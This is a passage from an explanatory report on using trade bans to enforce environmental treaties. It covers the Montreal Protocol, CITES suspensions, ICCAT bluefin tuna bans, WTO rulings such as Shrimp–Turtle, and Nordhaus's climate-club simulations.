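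The ban also applies chemical by chemical. Under paragraph 9 of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's amended text, a state counts as a non-member for any substance whose controls it has not accepted, so a member that did not ratify the amendments could lose trade in the newly controlled substances. Many members were slow to accept new controls. In 1997 the Protocol had 163 members, but only 116 had ratified the London amendment and 72 the Copenhagen amendment of 1992.

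### Why members were willing to enforce it

Barrett argues that the threat to ban trade was credible because of leakage, the movement of production to non-member countries. Both the chemistry and the treaty's accounting rules support this explanation. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage wherever it escapes, so any production that moved to non-members would have cancelled out part of the members' effort.

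The ban also cost members little. Each member's consumption limit already included imports, so a tonne bought from a non-member used up part of the limit that a domestic supplier could have filled. Banning the import left the permitted total unchanged and moved the sale to a firm in a member country. Some buyers probably paid more and exporters lost customers, but their governments were already phasing out the product. A ban on all trade, like the one Eichner and Pethig modelled, would have cost members far more.

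Firms that had switched to substitutes also had a reason to support the ban, because it meant that a refrigerator maker that had paid for a new coolant did not have to compete at home with imports that still used CFCs. DuPont, the leading American producer of CFCs, had announced in 1986 that substitutes could be sold in volume within five years, given suitable incentives. The ban provided one such incentive by closing the market to cheap foreign CFCs.

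The OECD found very few documented cases of companies moving factories to escape the protocol's controls. The trade ban may have deterred them, but wide membership also left few countries outside the protocol where they could move.

For a country that made no CFCs, the trade ban was harsher than the obligations of membership. A developing country that joined had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and rich members could produce up to 15 per cent above their own limits to supply it. A non-member would lose its supplies from members in 1993. By joining, a government could therefore give owners of existing refrigerators and air conditioners more years of access to the CFCs they needed.

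### Why South Korea, China and India joined

The supply cut-off was less of a threat to countries that could make their own CFCs. South Korea produced 36 per cent of the CFCs it consumed in 1989 and 52 per cent in 1990, and could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost more than any financial help it would get. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and its main markets, the United States and Europe, were both in the treaty. South Korea joined in 1992. The OECD treats it as perhaps the most important example of a country that joined because of the trade restrictions.

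Article 4 threatened electronics most through its possible ban on goods made with CFCs. South Korea joined the year before members concluded that they could not enforce such a ban. If fear for its electronics exports was decisive, the threat worked because nobody yet knew that the ban was impractical. South Korea had other reasons to join, including the ten-year delay and signals from multinational companies that they were abandoning CFCs. Its consumption in 1994 was still about 15 per cent higher than in 1986, which the delay allowed.

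China and India had their own factories too, and very large home markets. They used little in 1986, but their consumption was growing fast while rich countries were cutting theirs. The OECD gives these figures, in tonnes weighted by how much damage each chemical does to ozone:

| | 1986 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 364,000 | About 0 | −100% |
| European Community/Union | 343,000 | 39,700 | −88% |
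| Japan | 135,000 | 19,700 | −85% |
| China | 46,600 | 90,900 | +95% |
| South Korea | 11,500 | 13,100 | +15% |
| India | 2,390 | 7,000 | +193% |

China and India said they would join only if they received enough financial help. At the London meeting in 1990, members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying with the treaty. Rich members contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget. The initial budget for 1991–93 was $160 million, with another $80 million to cover China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members then agreed on $510 million for 1994–96 and $540 million for 1997–99.

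These are small sums next to the value of the industries involved. *Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis, argues that developing countries had a strong bargaining position over these payments and failed to exploit it. It also argues that the ten-year delay made the agreement less stable. Perhaps the trade ban kept the payments low, because a country that would lose trade by refusing to join needs less money to persuade it. The case does not prove this, but the two instruments clearly reinforced each other. The payments brought in countries that the ban might not have moved, and once those countries joined, the ban cut off more trade for those still outside.

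According to the OECD, very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before the London meeting, even though the treaty already included the delay and the trade restrictions. Membership then grew quickly. By 1997 only 24 states remained outside, most of them newly formed or at war. Together they had about 120 million people and no significant CFC industry. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* dates universal ratification to 2009. The Montreal Protocol Agreement Dashboard of IGSD, an environmental policy institute, now lists 198 members.

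This sequence fits the coordination game described above, in which a country benefits from joining once enough others have joined. It also shows that the ban alone did not bring in that many members.

### How much the ban explains

The order in which states ratified the protocol might help show whether free riding or the trade ban influenced them more. If free riding is the main force, each new member makes the next state less eager to join, because the newcomer's cuts protect everyone. A trade ban makes states more eager to join as membership grows, as in the coordination game. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, develops a method for measuring the balance between such forces. In his model, governments decide in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership rises over time. He uses ratification dates to estimate how much one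 state's decision sped up or delayed the others'. He then changes parts of the fitted model to explore what might cause this interaction. He also applies the method to European trade agreements and German investment treaties.

The first import ban began in January 1990, and members agreed on the Multilateral Fund later that year, so either the ban or the fund's payments could explain a rush of ratifications in the following years. Separating their effects requires a model, and any estimate depends on what the model assumes about how the benefits of membership grew.

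Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, reject free riding as the motive for staying out of the protocol. The states still outside in 1997 fit this view, since most were too new or too troubled to be calculating the gains from making CFCs. But the finding is weaker evidence against the ban than it first appears, because the treaty already threatened free riders with a loss of trade when states were deciding whether to ratify it. If that threat worked, few states would have stayed out in order to free ride.

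A more radical objection is that the treaty hardly changed anything, because states cut CFCs only as much as suited them individually. According to Wagner (2009) in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts rose almost in proportion to national income, as one would expect if each state were acting alone. Wagner objected that most of their emissions figures were imputed and showed larger cuts than countries reported to the United Nations. The method used to impute the figures may also have created the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that policymakers at the time had to rely on those same figures. This supports using the data to show what governments believed about one another, but is less convincing as a defence of using them to show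 what each government had done.

In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (2002), Swanson and Mason compared the path of CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did have an effect. Murdoch and Sandler studied cuts made in the late 1980s, before the trade ban began, so even if they were right about those cuts, their result would not show why South Korea joined in 1992.

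Self-interest largely explains why rich countries acted first. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar measures. The health benefits were large. Dutch and American researchers estimated that skin cancer rates would quadruple by 2100 without controls and double under the original treaty. Under the limits agreed in Copenhagen, they would peak around 2060 at about 10 per cent above the existing level. Unlike the states in the ten-state game, some rich states probably gained more from their own cuts than they spent on them, so they faced no dilemma over at least the first ones.

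The cuts also proved cheaper than industry had predicted. In 1987 American companies all argued that no economically viable alternatives existed. Within a few years electronics firms had found that they could clean some circuit boards with water, or redesign production so that the boards needed less cleaning. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year this way. In 1989 DuPont expected fluorocarbon-free technologies to replace 32 per cent of CFC use by 2000, and in 1993 it raised the estimate to 49 per cent. The treaty was partly responsible, since a guaranteed market encouraged companies to develop substitutes. But cheap substitutes also reduced the gain from free riding, so a modest trade penalty was enough to outweigh it. The same penalty might fail in an industry where the alternatives remained expensive.

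The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the ban, the money and the other incentives. The evidence that the ban worked is strongest for countries that exported to rich members and expected little help from the Fund, and South Korea is the clearest example. It is weakest for the first signatories, which had their own reasons to act, and for China and India, which openly made money a condition of joining.

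### Breaches by members

The ban in Article 4 applies only to states that have not accepted the controls, so it does not automatically punish a member that accepts them and then breaks them. Members deal with such cases through a separate procedure, under which a state can also report itself. A committee of ten members examines a suspected breach and seeks an amicable solution, and the full meeting of members then decides what to do. The meeting can recommend financial help or issue a caution, and it might be able to suspend a member's rights.

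Russia was the most serious early case of non-compliance. It was still producing CFCs in 1996, when industrialised members should have stopped. Russia reported its own difficulties, and the other members recommended international funding to help it close its factories. Russia also restricted its exports to developing-country members and other former Soviet states. Formerly communist countries did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so help came from the Global Environment Facility, which by 1997 had approved projects worth nearly $120 million in eleven countries.

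This treatment resembles what Chayes and Chayes recommend for breaches caused by a lack of capacity. *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers* (Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo, 2022) also describes the treaty's response to breaches as mainly assistance, with little punishment. Barrett's argument that a cheat can always be treated like a non-member holds in principle, since suspension could have a similar effect. But members were reluctant to punish one another with trade restrictions. In 1997 they agreed that every member must license its imports and exports of the chemicals, but rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to do so.

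Members introduced licensing in response to smuggling. Rich countries had stopped making CFCs, but owners of old refrigerators and air conditioners still needed them, and developing countries could still produce them legally. Recycled CFCs were also exempt from the limits, so a smuggler could label new CFCs as recycled. The OECD reports an estimate of 20,000 tonnes of illegal trade a year. Members also responded with Article 4A (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), which requires any member that cannot stop producing a chemical by its deadline to ban exports of used and recycled supplies of that chemical, except for destruction. This restriction is narrow and mainly serves to close a loophole.

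Secret production is harder to deal with. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly in foam, had been rising since about 2012, although members reported almost no production. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite work by Rigby and colleagues that linked the increase to China. Emissions soon fell again, after Chinese authorities had inspected factories and shut down illegal ones. Other members did not impose a trade ban. They would have had to punish a government for what appeared to be illegal activity by private firms, and the first public evidence had come about six years after the emissions began to rise. Violations of many other treaties would be even harder to detect, because they don't release a gas that lingers in the air, as CFC-11 does, where independent scientists can measure it.

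Ordinary trade agreements can also influence members' behaviour. Many regional ones, which lower tariffs among a limited group of countries, require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals. A later version of the work by Abman and colleagues, *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, finds that signing a new agreement without such a provision raises a country's consumption of these chemicals relative to its Montreal target, and that the provisions offset this increase. Much of the effect is in countries that were already using less than the Protocol allowed. For example, a country with a limit of 100 tonnes might use 60, and a trade agreement without the provision might raise this to 75. The country would still comply, but some of the extra protection would be lost.

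The same research finds that countries with more trade agreements, especially agreements with ozone provisions, ratify faster. This suggests that governments can use access to trade to support an environmental treaty without threatening a ban. However, governments that choose such provisions may have been keener on the treaty to begin with.

### Similar clauses in other agreements

The Kigali Amendment covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many uses. HFCs do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment took effect in 2019, and China, India and the United States have all ratified it. Its ban on trade in HFCs with non-members does not begin until 2033, so no government has yet lost HFC trade under it. This complicates the argument in *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* that the treaty's penalties explain the fall in HFCs among the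 amendment's members. Companies and governments may already be preparing for 2033, but the fall could also reflect cheaper substitutes or domestic laws that would have existed anyway.

The Basel Convention of 1989, which controls trade in hazardous waste, forbids its members to trade such waste with non-members. It has been in force since 1992, and nearly every state has joined. The United States signed it in 1990 but has never ratified it. The ban has put limited pressure on the United States because the convention allows members to make separate waste agreements with non-members, provided the waste is managed in an environmentally sound way. The United States has such agreements with other rich countries. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol also exempts some non-members, but only those that meet the treaty's full controls.

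Some campaigners and lawyers want a similar clause in the proposed United Nations treaty on plastic pollution. *Non-party trade provisions in multilateral environmental agreements* urges negotiators to consider banning all imports of the plastics, raw materials, products and waste that the treaty covers if they come from non-members. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than the ozone ban. The original Montreal list had only eight chemicals, and members still gave up on tracing goods made with them. Plastics are in most manufactured goods and their packaging, and some of the largest producers of the raw materials oppose limits on production. If those producers stayed out, members would lose supplies that many of their factories need. Governments have also struggled to agree on the treaty itself, and a negotiating session in Geneva in August 2025 ended without a text.

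## Import bans for wildlife and tuna, and the limits set by trade law

The Montreal Protocol bans trade with non-members, but its members mostly responded to breaches of its rules by offering help. Two conservation bodies, one for endangered species and one for Atlantic tuna, have also used import bans to punish states that break or undermine their rules, often enough that there is a record of how those states responded.

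### How CITES suspends trade

CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, took effect in 1975. It has 185 members and covers more than 40,900 species, according to Harris, Botchwey and colleagues (2025) in *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties*. Members allow trade in the most endangered species only in exceptional cases. For most of the others, the exporting state must issue a permit, and its scientists must first find that the export will not threaten the species' survival. Like Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, CITES restricts trade with non-members. DeSombre explains in *Environmental Harm as Economic Subsidy* that members can trade listed species with them only if the non-members' documents meet the treaty's requirements.

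The original CITES treaty did not provide for sanctions against states that break its rules. Sand (2013), in *Enforcing CITES*, describes how members created sanctions through a series of resolutions, and counts at least 43 states targeted since 1985.

A case usually begins with a failure that the CITES secretariat can document, such as a missing annual report, an inadequate wildlife law or exports that look too high. The secretariat or a scientific committee questions the government. If the answers are poor, the Standing Committee, a group of members that meets between the main conferences, sets a deadline and may ask for an action plan. If the state misses the deadline, the committee can recommend that all members suspend trade with it in one species or in every listed species. TRAFFIC's *How is CITES sharpening its teeth for better compliance* describes one such deadline, which gave Ecuador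 120 days to make its shark trade comply with CITES rules.

The recommendation is not binding, so each member then decides whether to stop shipments at its own border. Law professor Voigt and former CITES head Scanlon reported in 2023 that Switzerland, the treaty's depositary, had often questioned the legal basis for these sanctions. At the 2025 conference, the United States proposed an amendment to stress that the committee's recommendations are non-binding.

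Suspensions are common. Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 recommendations to suspend trade that were in place in early 2023. An earlier CITES document lists 66 combinations of species and country that, by January 2018, had been suspended for more than two years under just one review procedure. Most suspensions are narrow. Save the Elephants' *CITES committee deploys trade bans, eyes September meet* describes a meeting where the committee suspended trade in seahorses from Guinea and Senegal, corals from Fiji and chameleons from three African states. The committee also gave another 14 members 60 days to submit overdue annual reports or face sanctions.

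### Mexico and the totoaba

The totoaba is a large fish that lives in the Gulf of California, and smugglers sell its swim bladder for high prices in China. The illegal gillnets that catch it also drown the vaquita, a small porpoise found nowhere else.

In November 2022 the Standing Committee gave Mexico until 28 February 2023 to produce an adequate plan for keeping illegal boats and nets out of the vaquita's habitat. It also instructed the secretariat to recommend a trade suspension if Mexico failed, so no further vote was needed. Mexico submitted a plan one day before the deadline, but it lacked clear timetables and milestones, as CITES's *Compliance action plan of Mexico on Totoaba (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023) explains. On 27 March the secretariat recommended that members suspend commercial trade with Mexico in every listed species.

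CITES lists nearly 3,150 Mexican species, so the suspension threatened much more than the trade in one fish. EcoAméricas' *Cites raps Mexico over vaquitas, calls for trade ban* names mahogany, tarantulas, orchids and reptile leather among the affected exports. According to JD Supra, the United States stopped shipments on 27 March, the day the suspension began. A high-level Mexican delegation was in Geneva from 27 to 30 March, and Mexico sent a revised plan on 7 April. CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2023) ended the suspension on 13 April, after 17 days.

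The suspension clearly produced a better plan, but its effect on fishing is less certain. In CITES's *Totoabas (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2025), the secretariat found that Mexico had met 81 of the plan's 101 milestones, up from 53 in late 2023. Concrete blocks on the seabed and better enforcement had sharply reduced gillnet fishing in the core of the vaquita's habitat, which covers about 225 square kilometres. But the Mexican navy had started placing the blocks in 2022, before the suspension. Illegal fishing continued in the wider refuge, and some of it had moved elsewhere. In 2023, experts from the International Union for Conservation of Nature disputed that there was any reduction outside the core area, according to Mexico News Daily.

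The vaquita population fell by 98.6 per cent between 2011 and 2018 and has stayed at around ten animals since. The United States had already banned seafood from the area before the CITES suspension, according to SeafoodSource's *CITES sanctions Mexico for failure to stomp out illegal fishing threatening vaquita*, but that ban had not stopped the fishing either. Mexico's government could rewrite a plan in days, but it could not quickly defeat the criminal groups that run the trade or persuade fishers to use legal nets they consider ineffective.

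### How other states have responded

Laos took much longer than Mexico to get its suspension lifted. CITES members suspended trade with Laos in 2023 over wildlife trafficking and poorly regulated tiger and bear farms, and lifted the suspension in November 2026. UA.News' *CITES lifts trade sanctions against Laos* reports that the authorities had inspected 25 shops and ordered six to close. An investigation in 2025 had found 35 illegal outlets in two cities, and six or seven of them were still trading in August 2026. Some conservationists thought the suspension was lifted too early, because Laos had not yet prosecuted the leaders of the illegal trade.

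The prospect of a trade suspension is sometimes enough to make a country comply. In July 2026, Ghana avoided a recommendation against its trade in chameleons and emperor scorpions after it supplied scientific assessments, according to ABC Color's *CITES revisará el comercio de varias especies amenazadas, incluidos tiburones y anguilas* (2026).

Cambodia has so far been harder to influence. It exported more than 182,000 long-tailed macaques between 2020 and 2024, mostly for medical research. Mongabay's *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade* (2025) reports that five of Cambodia's six registered breeding farms claimed more births than the secretariat thought biologically plausible, which suggested that some of the monkeys came from the wild. The Standing Committee nevertheless rejected a suspension. *CITES sides with industry*, by the campaign group Rise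 for Animals, claims that countries which buy the monkeys were largely responsible. This account is partisan, but it fits the second of the five conditions above, that the states threatening a penalty must want to impose it. In October 2026 the secretariat found that Cambodia had not proved it had fully carried out any of six later recommendations, according to UA.News' *CITES reports minimal progress by Cambodia in controlling macaque exports*.

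There is little systematic evidence on whether suspensions work. *International protection of endangered species in the face of wildlife trade* (2017) judges them successful by how quickly sanctioned states return to compliance. Voigt and Scanlon also think suspensions have sped up compliance, although nearly half of members still lacked fully adequate laws in 2023. But a state can often return to compliance by filing a report, passing a law or writing a plan, so compliance may be a poor measure of how the animals are faring.

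Counting only the sanctions that members impose, by contrast, tends to understate how well threats of sanctions work. It leaves out the states that gave in when threatened, so those that remain are disproportionately the stubborn ones. A reliable estimate would need to compare threatened states with similar states that faced no threat.

### Bluefin tuna and changing flags

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) had a free-riding problem in the 1990s. Its members had agreed to limit their catches of bluefin tuna, but a fishing vessel has to follow only the rules accepted by its flag state, the state where it is registered. Owners could escape the limits by registering their ships in a state outside ICCAT.

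In 1994 members adopted a procedure for identifying non-members whose vessels undermined the limits, asking those states to control the vessels, and banning bluefin imports from states that did not. The threat was strong because most of the valuable catch went to one market, Japan.

ICCAT could also trace the fish, because members required imported bluefin to come with a document naming the vessel's flag state and where it had caught the fish. Japan's import records showed bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, none of which belonged to ICCAT or reported such catches to it. Members had also seen vessels with these flags fishing in the Mediterranean.

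In 1996 ICCAT recommended bans on imports of bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama. The bans on Belize and Honduras took effect in August 1997, and the ban on Panama took effect in January 1998. Unlike CITES suspensions, ICCAT recommendations bind members that do not formally object.

All three states changed their conduct. Panama removed offending vessels from its register and joined ICCAT in 1998, and members agreed to lift its ban the following year. Honduras joined in 2001. Belize also tightened its register and joined in 2005. ICCAT lifted its bluefin bans on Honduras and Belize in the early 2000s. The bans probably worked because these states earned little from each tuna vessel they registered, so they lost little by dropping it.

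The owners had much more to lose, and many registered their ships under other flags. Some chose Equatorial Guinea, although it already belonged to ICCAT and had no bluefin quota. In 1999 ICCAT banned imports of its bluefin too, the first time it had used such a ban against a member. It later targeted other flag states, including Cambodia and Sierra Leone. Changing flags was cheap and quick, while identifying a new flag state, warning it and agreeing on a ban could take years.

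ICCAT therefore began to target ships as well as states. In 2002 its members agreed to list authorised large fishing vessels and refuse tuna from any not on the list. An owner who reregistered a ship under a new flag could then get access to the market only if the new flag state also vouched for the ship. Japan and Taiwan, where many of the owners lived or had bought their ships, worked together to scrap some vessels and bring others under control.

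The bluefin bans show that a trade penalty can get a government to comply without ending the harmful activity. If the activity can move to another country, the penalty has to apply to the firms or equipment involved, wherever they go.

### What the Shrimp–Turtle rulings allow

The WTO's main agreement on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), generally prohibits import bans and discrimination between members. A ban that depends on how the exporting state behaves usually breaks both rules, so it needs an exception. Article XX contains the main exceptions for environmental measures. Paragraph (b) covers measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Paragraph (g) covers measures related to conserving exhaustible natural resources, if the importing state also restricts production or consumption at home.

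These exceptions once looked too narrow to justify import bans. In 1991 and 1994, two GATT panels ruled against an American ban on tuna from countries whose fishing methods killed too many dolphins, though GATT members never adopted either ruling.

The most important case concerned shrimp nets, which can drown sea turtles. American law required the country's own shrimp fishers to use nets with a trapdoor that let turtles escape. From 1991 it also restricted shrimp imports from countries that did not protect turtles. The government first applied the import restrictions only to countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, but in December 1995 an American court ordered it to apply them to all shrimp-fishing countries. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

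A panel ruled against the United States in 1998. Later that year the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court, also found the ban unlawful, but its reasoning implied that a better-designed ban could be lawful. It applied the exceptions in two steps.

First, the ban had to have a close and genuine link to a goal listed in Article XX, and the judges found that it did. They accepted that living animals can be an exhaustible resource and that requiring turtle-safe nets helped conserve turtles. They noted that the turtles migrated through American waters, and did not decide whether a state could protect animals that never entered its waters.

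Second, the United States had to apply the ban without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and without using it as disguised protectionism, and it failed this test. It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious effort to reach one with the four complainants. It gave Caribbean countries three years to adapt but gave the Asian countries about four months. It also required essentially the same programme as its own, whatever the local conditions, and refused shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the exporting country was not certified. Countries it turned down had no proper hearing or appeal.

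The United States kept the law but applied it differently. It accepted foreign programmes that were as effective as its own, offered technical help and began negotiating with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body ruled for the United States. The Body held that a country must make serious, good-faith efforts to negotiate an agreement but does not have to secure one. Otherwise, any country could block a lawful ban by refusing to sign.

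These rulings should help a treaty that invites every state to join and applies its penalties evenly. But the WTO has never ruled on trade penalties that a treaty prescribes against non-members. DeSombre, writing before the first appeal ruling, doubted that the CITES and Montreal rules against non-members would be allowed under trade law. No state has directly challenged a CITES compliance measure at the WTO, although some have threatened to. Voigt and Scanlon expect a challenge as CITES extends to more commercially valuable sharks and timber.

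Governments can also ask for an exemption in advance. In 2003 WTO members granted one for the Kimberley Process, a scheme against "conflict diamonds" in which participants trade rough diamonds only with one another.

Trade law requires a sanction to be linked to a listed goal, which is a problem for the sanctions favoured in game theory because they can fall on any goods. A ban on CFCs to protect the ozone layer is much easier to defend in law than a tariff on shoes for the same purpose. But restricting sanctions to goods closely tied to the problem may leave less trade to threaten.

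### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must concern nuclear materials or military supplies, or be taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". A separate clause covers measures a state takes to meet its obligations under the United Nations Charter to maintain peace, such as sanctions ordered by the Security Council.

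For decades states disagreed about whether a WTO panel could review such a claim. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods passing through Russia. The panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and described one as armed conflict, acute tension or crisis, or general instability. A state must then explain in good faith which essential security interest is at stake, and its measures must be a plausible way to protect it. Russia met this test because of its conflict with Ukraine.

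A 2020 panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was also an emergency and justified keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible security reason for Saudi Arabia not to prosecute a pirate operation that was stealing the broadcaster's programmes.

In December 2022 other panels rejected American claims, finding that worldwide overcapacity in steel and aluminium was not an emergency in international relations and that tensions over Hong Kong were not serious enough to justify new labelling rules for its goods. The United States maintained that only it could judge its own security and appealed.

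A sanction meant to prevent a future danger may therefore be hard to defend under the emergency clause unless relations between the states are already in crisis. But panels don't have to follow earlier rulings, and the United States has not accepted their approach.

### How the WTO enforces its own rules

The WTO cannot fine a state or force it to change its laws. If a state loses a case and does not comply within a reasonable period, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with higher tariffs. Arbitrators limit the retaliation to the equivalent of the trade the winner is losing. Retaliation normally cannot make up for losses from the years the case was in progress.

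This limit can be too low to deter free riding if too few of the injured states retaliate. In the ten-state game above, a state that withholds its contribution gains 3 and reduces the payoff of each of the other nine by 2. If only one of them retaliates in proportion to its own loss, the free rider loses 2 and keeps a net gain of 1. If all nine retaliate, it loses 18.

Small states have more trouble retaliating because their tariffs barely affect a large economy and raise prices for their own consumers. In 2000 arbitrators allowed Ecuador to retaliate against the European Union by up to $201.6 million a year in a dispute over bananas. In 2007 they allowed Antigua and Barbuda to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year over restrictions on online gambling. Both could suspend protection for the other side's intellectual property, which promised more leverage than tariffs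 on goods, but neither did. By contrast, the European Union could make a credible threat in the steel dispute of 2002–03 because it was a large market for American exports.

The WTO's dispute system has been weaker since its appeals court stopped working. The court, called the Appellate Body, has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. The United States, which argued that the judges had exceeded their powers, blocked new appointments, and in December 2019 the number fell below three. The court now has no judges, but WTO members can still appeal, and a panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. A state that loses can therefore block its opponent from getting permission to retaliate by filing an appeal. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings, and Indonesia did it after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports.

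Some members, including the European Union and China, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The United States has not joined them. The European Union has also changed its law so that it can retaliate when an opponent uses an appeal to block a case.

Without the Appellate Body, a group of states can more easily impose treaty sanctions of doubtful legality, because they can avoid a final ruling against them. But their targets may also be quicker to retaliate without permission, and no arbitrator would then limit the size of the retaliation. Large economies benefit most, since they can do more damage and withstand more in return.

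### Are trade sanctions a weapon of large markets?

Critics object that trade sanctions let rich countries bully poor ones. Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 suspensions, all against developing countries, and call the use of these measures inconsistent. ICCAT's early bans also targeted small states. Yet in 2007, the European Union exceeded its eastern bluefin quota and faced no import ban. ICCAT's scientists estimated the total catch at about 61,000 tonnes that year, against a limit of 29,500, but ICCAT let the EU make up for its excess through smaller quotas in later years.

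An earlier CITES case also suggests that the target's size affects whether sanctions are imposed. In the early 1990s, members raised the possibility of sanctions against both China and Taiwan over illegal wildlife trade, but the United States imposed them only on Taiwan.

Commercial motives add to the suspicion. DeSombre found in earlier work that almost all American environmental sanctions arose because they benefited an industry as well as the environment. For example, shrimp fishers who had to buy turtle-safe nets had an interest in keeping out competitors who did not.

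Defenders can reply that much of the threatened wildlife lives in developing countries, whose governments often lack the staff to file reports and enforce permits. This explains part of the pattern, but it is also a reason to offer help before punishment. CITES now has an assistance programme for states that struggle to comply. The explanation is weaker for countries that buy illegal wildlife. The 2025 conference asked China and the United States to do more about totoaba smuggling but did not threaten them as it had threatened Mexico.

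Another reply is that rules can restrain powerful countries. The four Asian countries in the shrimp case won more flexible standards, fairer procedures and an offer of technical help, although the American law remained in place. One country's commercial interests also have less influence over decisions by a treaty's members than over decisions made in Washington or Brussels. These protections are weaker without a working appeals court.

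DeSombre proposes replacing bans with import duties equal to what a foreign producer saves by not protecting the environment. A shrimp exporter could then choose between paying the duty and using turtle-safe nets, and an importing country could not charge for protection that it did not require of its own producers. Duties would be fairer to individual firms than bans, but much of the free riding would continue, as it would with a border adjustment.

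The strength of a trade threat depends on the size of the market behind it, so no procedure can remove the underlying inequality. Even a rich country may have too little leverage. In the early 1990s Austria passed a law that required labels on tropical timber and raised the tariff on it by 70 per cent. Austria repealed the law after exporting countries complained and Austrian companies faced threats of a boycott.

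Members with large markets will provide most of the force behind any treaty's trade penalties, and smaller members have to rely on common rules to prevent abuse. Voigt and Scanlon warn that arbitrary threats could end up harming CITES itself, and suggest a separate compliance committee with enough time to treat similar cases alike.

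## Climate clubs: what the simulations find

No climate treaty yet penalises outsiders through trade, so economists have had to simulate the effect of such a penalty. Their results vary widely. In one well-known model, a tariff of about 2 per cent leads every region to adopt a modest carbon price. In another, a tariff of that size can break up a group of countries that would otherwise have cooperated. Much of the difference depends on whether outsiders can retaliate and whether founding members can leave.

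### Nordhaus's proposal

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposed an agreement with two main provisions. Each member uses a tax, a permit market or both to keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, such as $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide. All members charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

Unlike a border adjustment, the tariff does not depend on how much carbon was emitted in making a product, because much of a free rider's pollution does not come from making exports. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations.

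Even a uniform tariff can cost a free rider an amount close to the harm that the free rider does. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of damage worldwide, the United States would do $16 billion of damage to other countries each year by staying out of an otherwise universal club, because it would emit about 800 million tonnes more. A 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States $10 billion. Across all 15 regions in Nordhaus's model, the same calculation gives totals of $124 billion of harm and $102 billion of tariff costs.

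He accepts that the tariff would conflict with existing trade law. He would amend the rules to permit it and to forbid retaliation, rather than try to fit it into the exceptions described above.

The club has to raise carbon prices far above what countries would choose alone. In the simplest version of the model, a country's share of the damage equals its share of world output. A country with 10 per cent of world output would then choose a carbon price of $2.50 when the global damage is $25. With the actual distribution of output, the average price countries choose is about 12 per cent of the efficient price.

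### How the model finds a stable club

Nordhaus's simulation uses data for 2011. Each region compares the cost of cutting emissions with the damage it avoids, and then adds what it gains or loses from tariffs. A club is stable if no region, and no group of regions acting together, would gain by joining or leaving.

With 15 regions, there are 32,768 possible clubs. The computer starts with one of them, picks some regions at random and switches their membership, so that members leave and non-members join. If all the regions that switched are better off, it keeps the new club. Otherwise, it goes back to the old one. It repeats this until no switch succeeds or the same few clubs keep replacing one another.

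Nordhaus uses the United States to illustrate the choice, assuming the other rich countries have joined at a price of $25. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Stay out | Join | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining raises American spending on emissions cuts from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion and prevents another $3.4 billion of damage to the United States, a net loss of $8.2 billion. With a tariff, the country loses $15.6 billion in trade if it stays out and gains $36.7 billion if it joins. So about 70 per cent of the trade incentive comes from the chance to tax imports from countries still outside the club. That part shrinks as the club grows and disappears once every country has joined. But in this example the $15.6 billion penalty for staying out would be enough on its own to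 outweigh the net loss from joining.

### Participation at different prices and tariffs

Nordhaus ran the model for four carbon prices and for tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent, a total of 44 combinations. In each run he set the global damage per tonne equal to the agreed price. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. When he started the model with no tariff and a group made up of the industrialised countries that had accepted limits under Kyoto, the group always broke up.

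| Agreed price per tonne | Emissions cut if all regions join | Participation with a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All or most regions, even at very low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | 9 regions at 1%; all from about 2% |
| $50 | 36% | About 3 regions at 2%; 13 at 6% |
| $100 | 72% | About 4 regions at 9%; not all even at 10% |

In six of the 44 combinations, clubs kept replacing one another and the simulation never settled on one. The figures of about three and about four regions are averages over those clubs.

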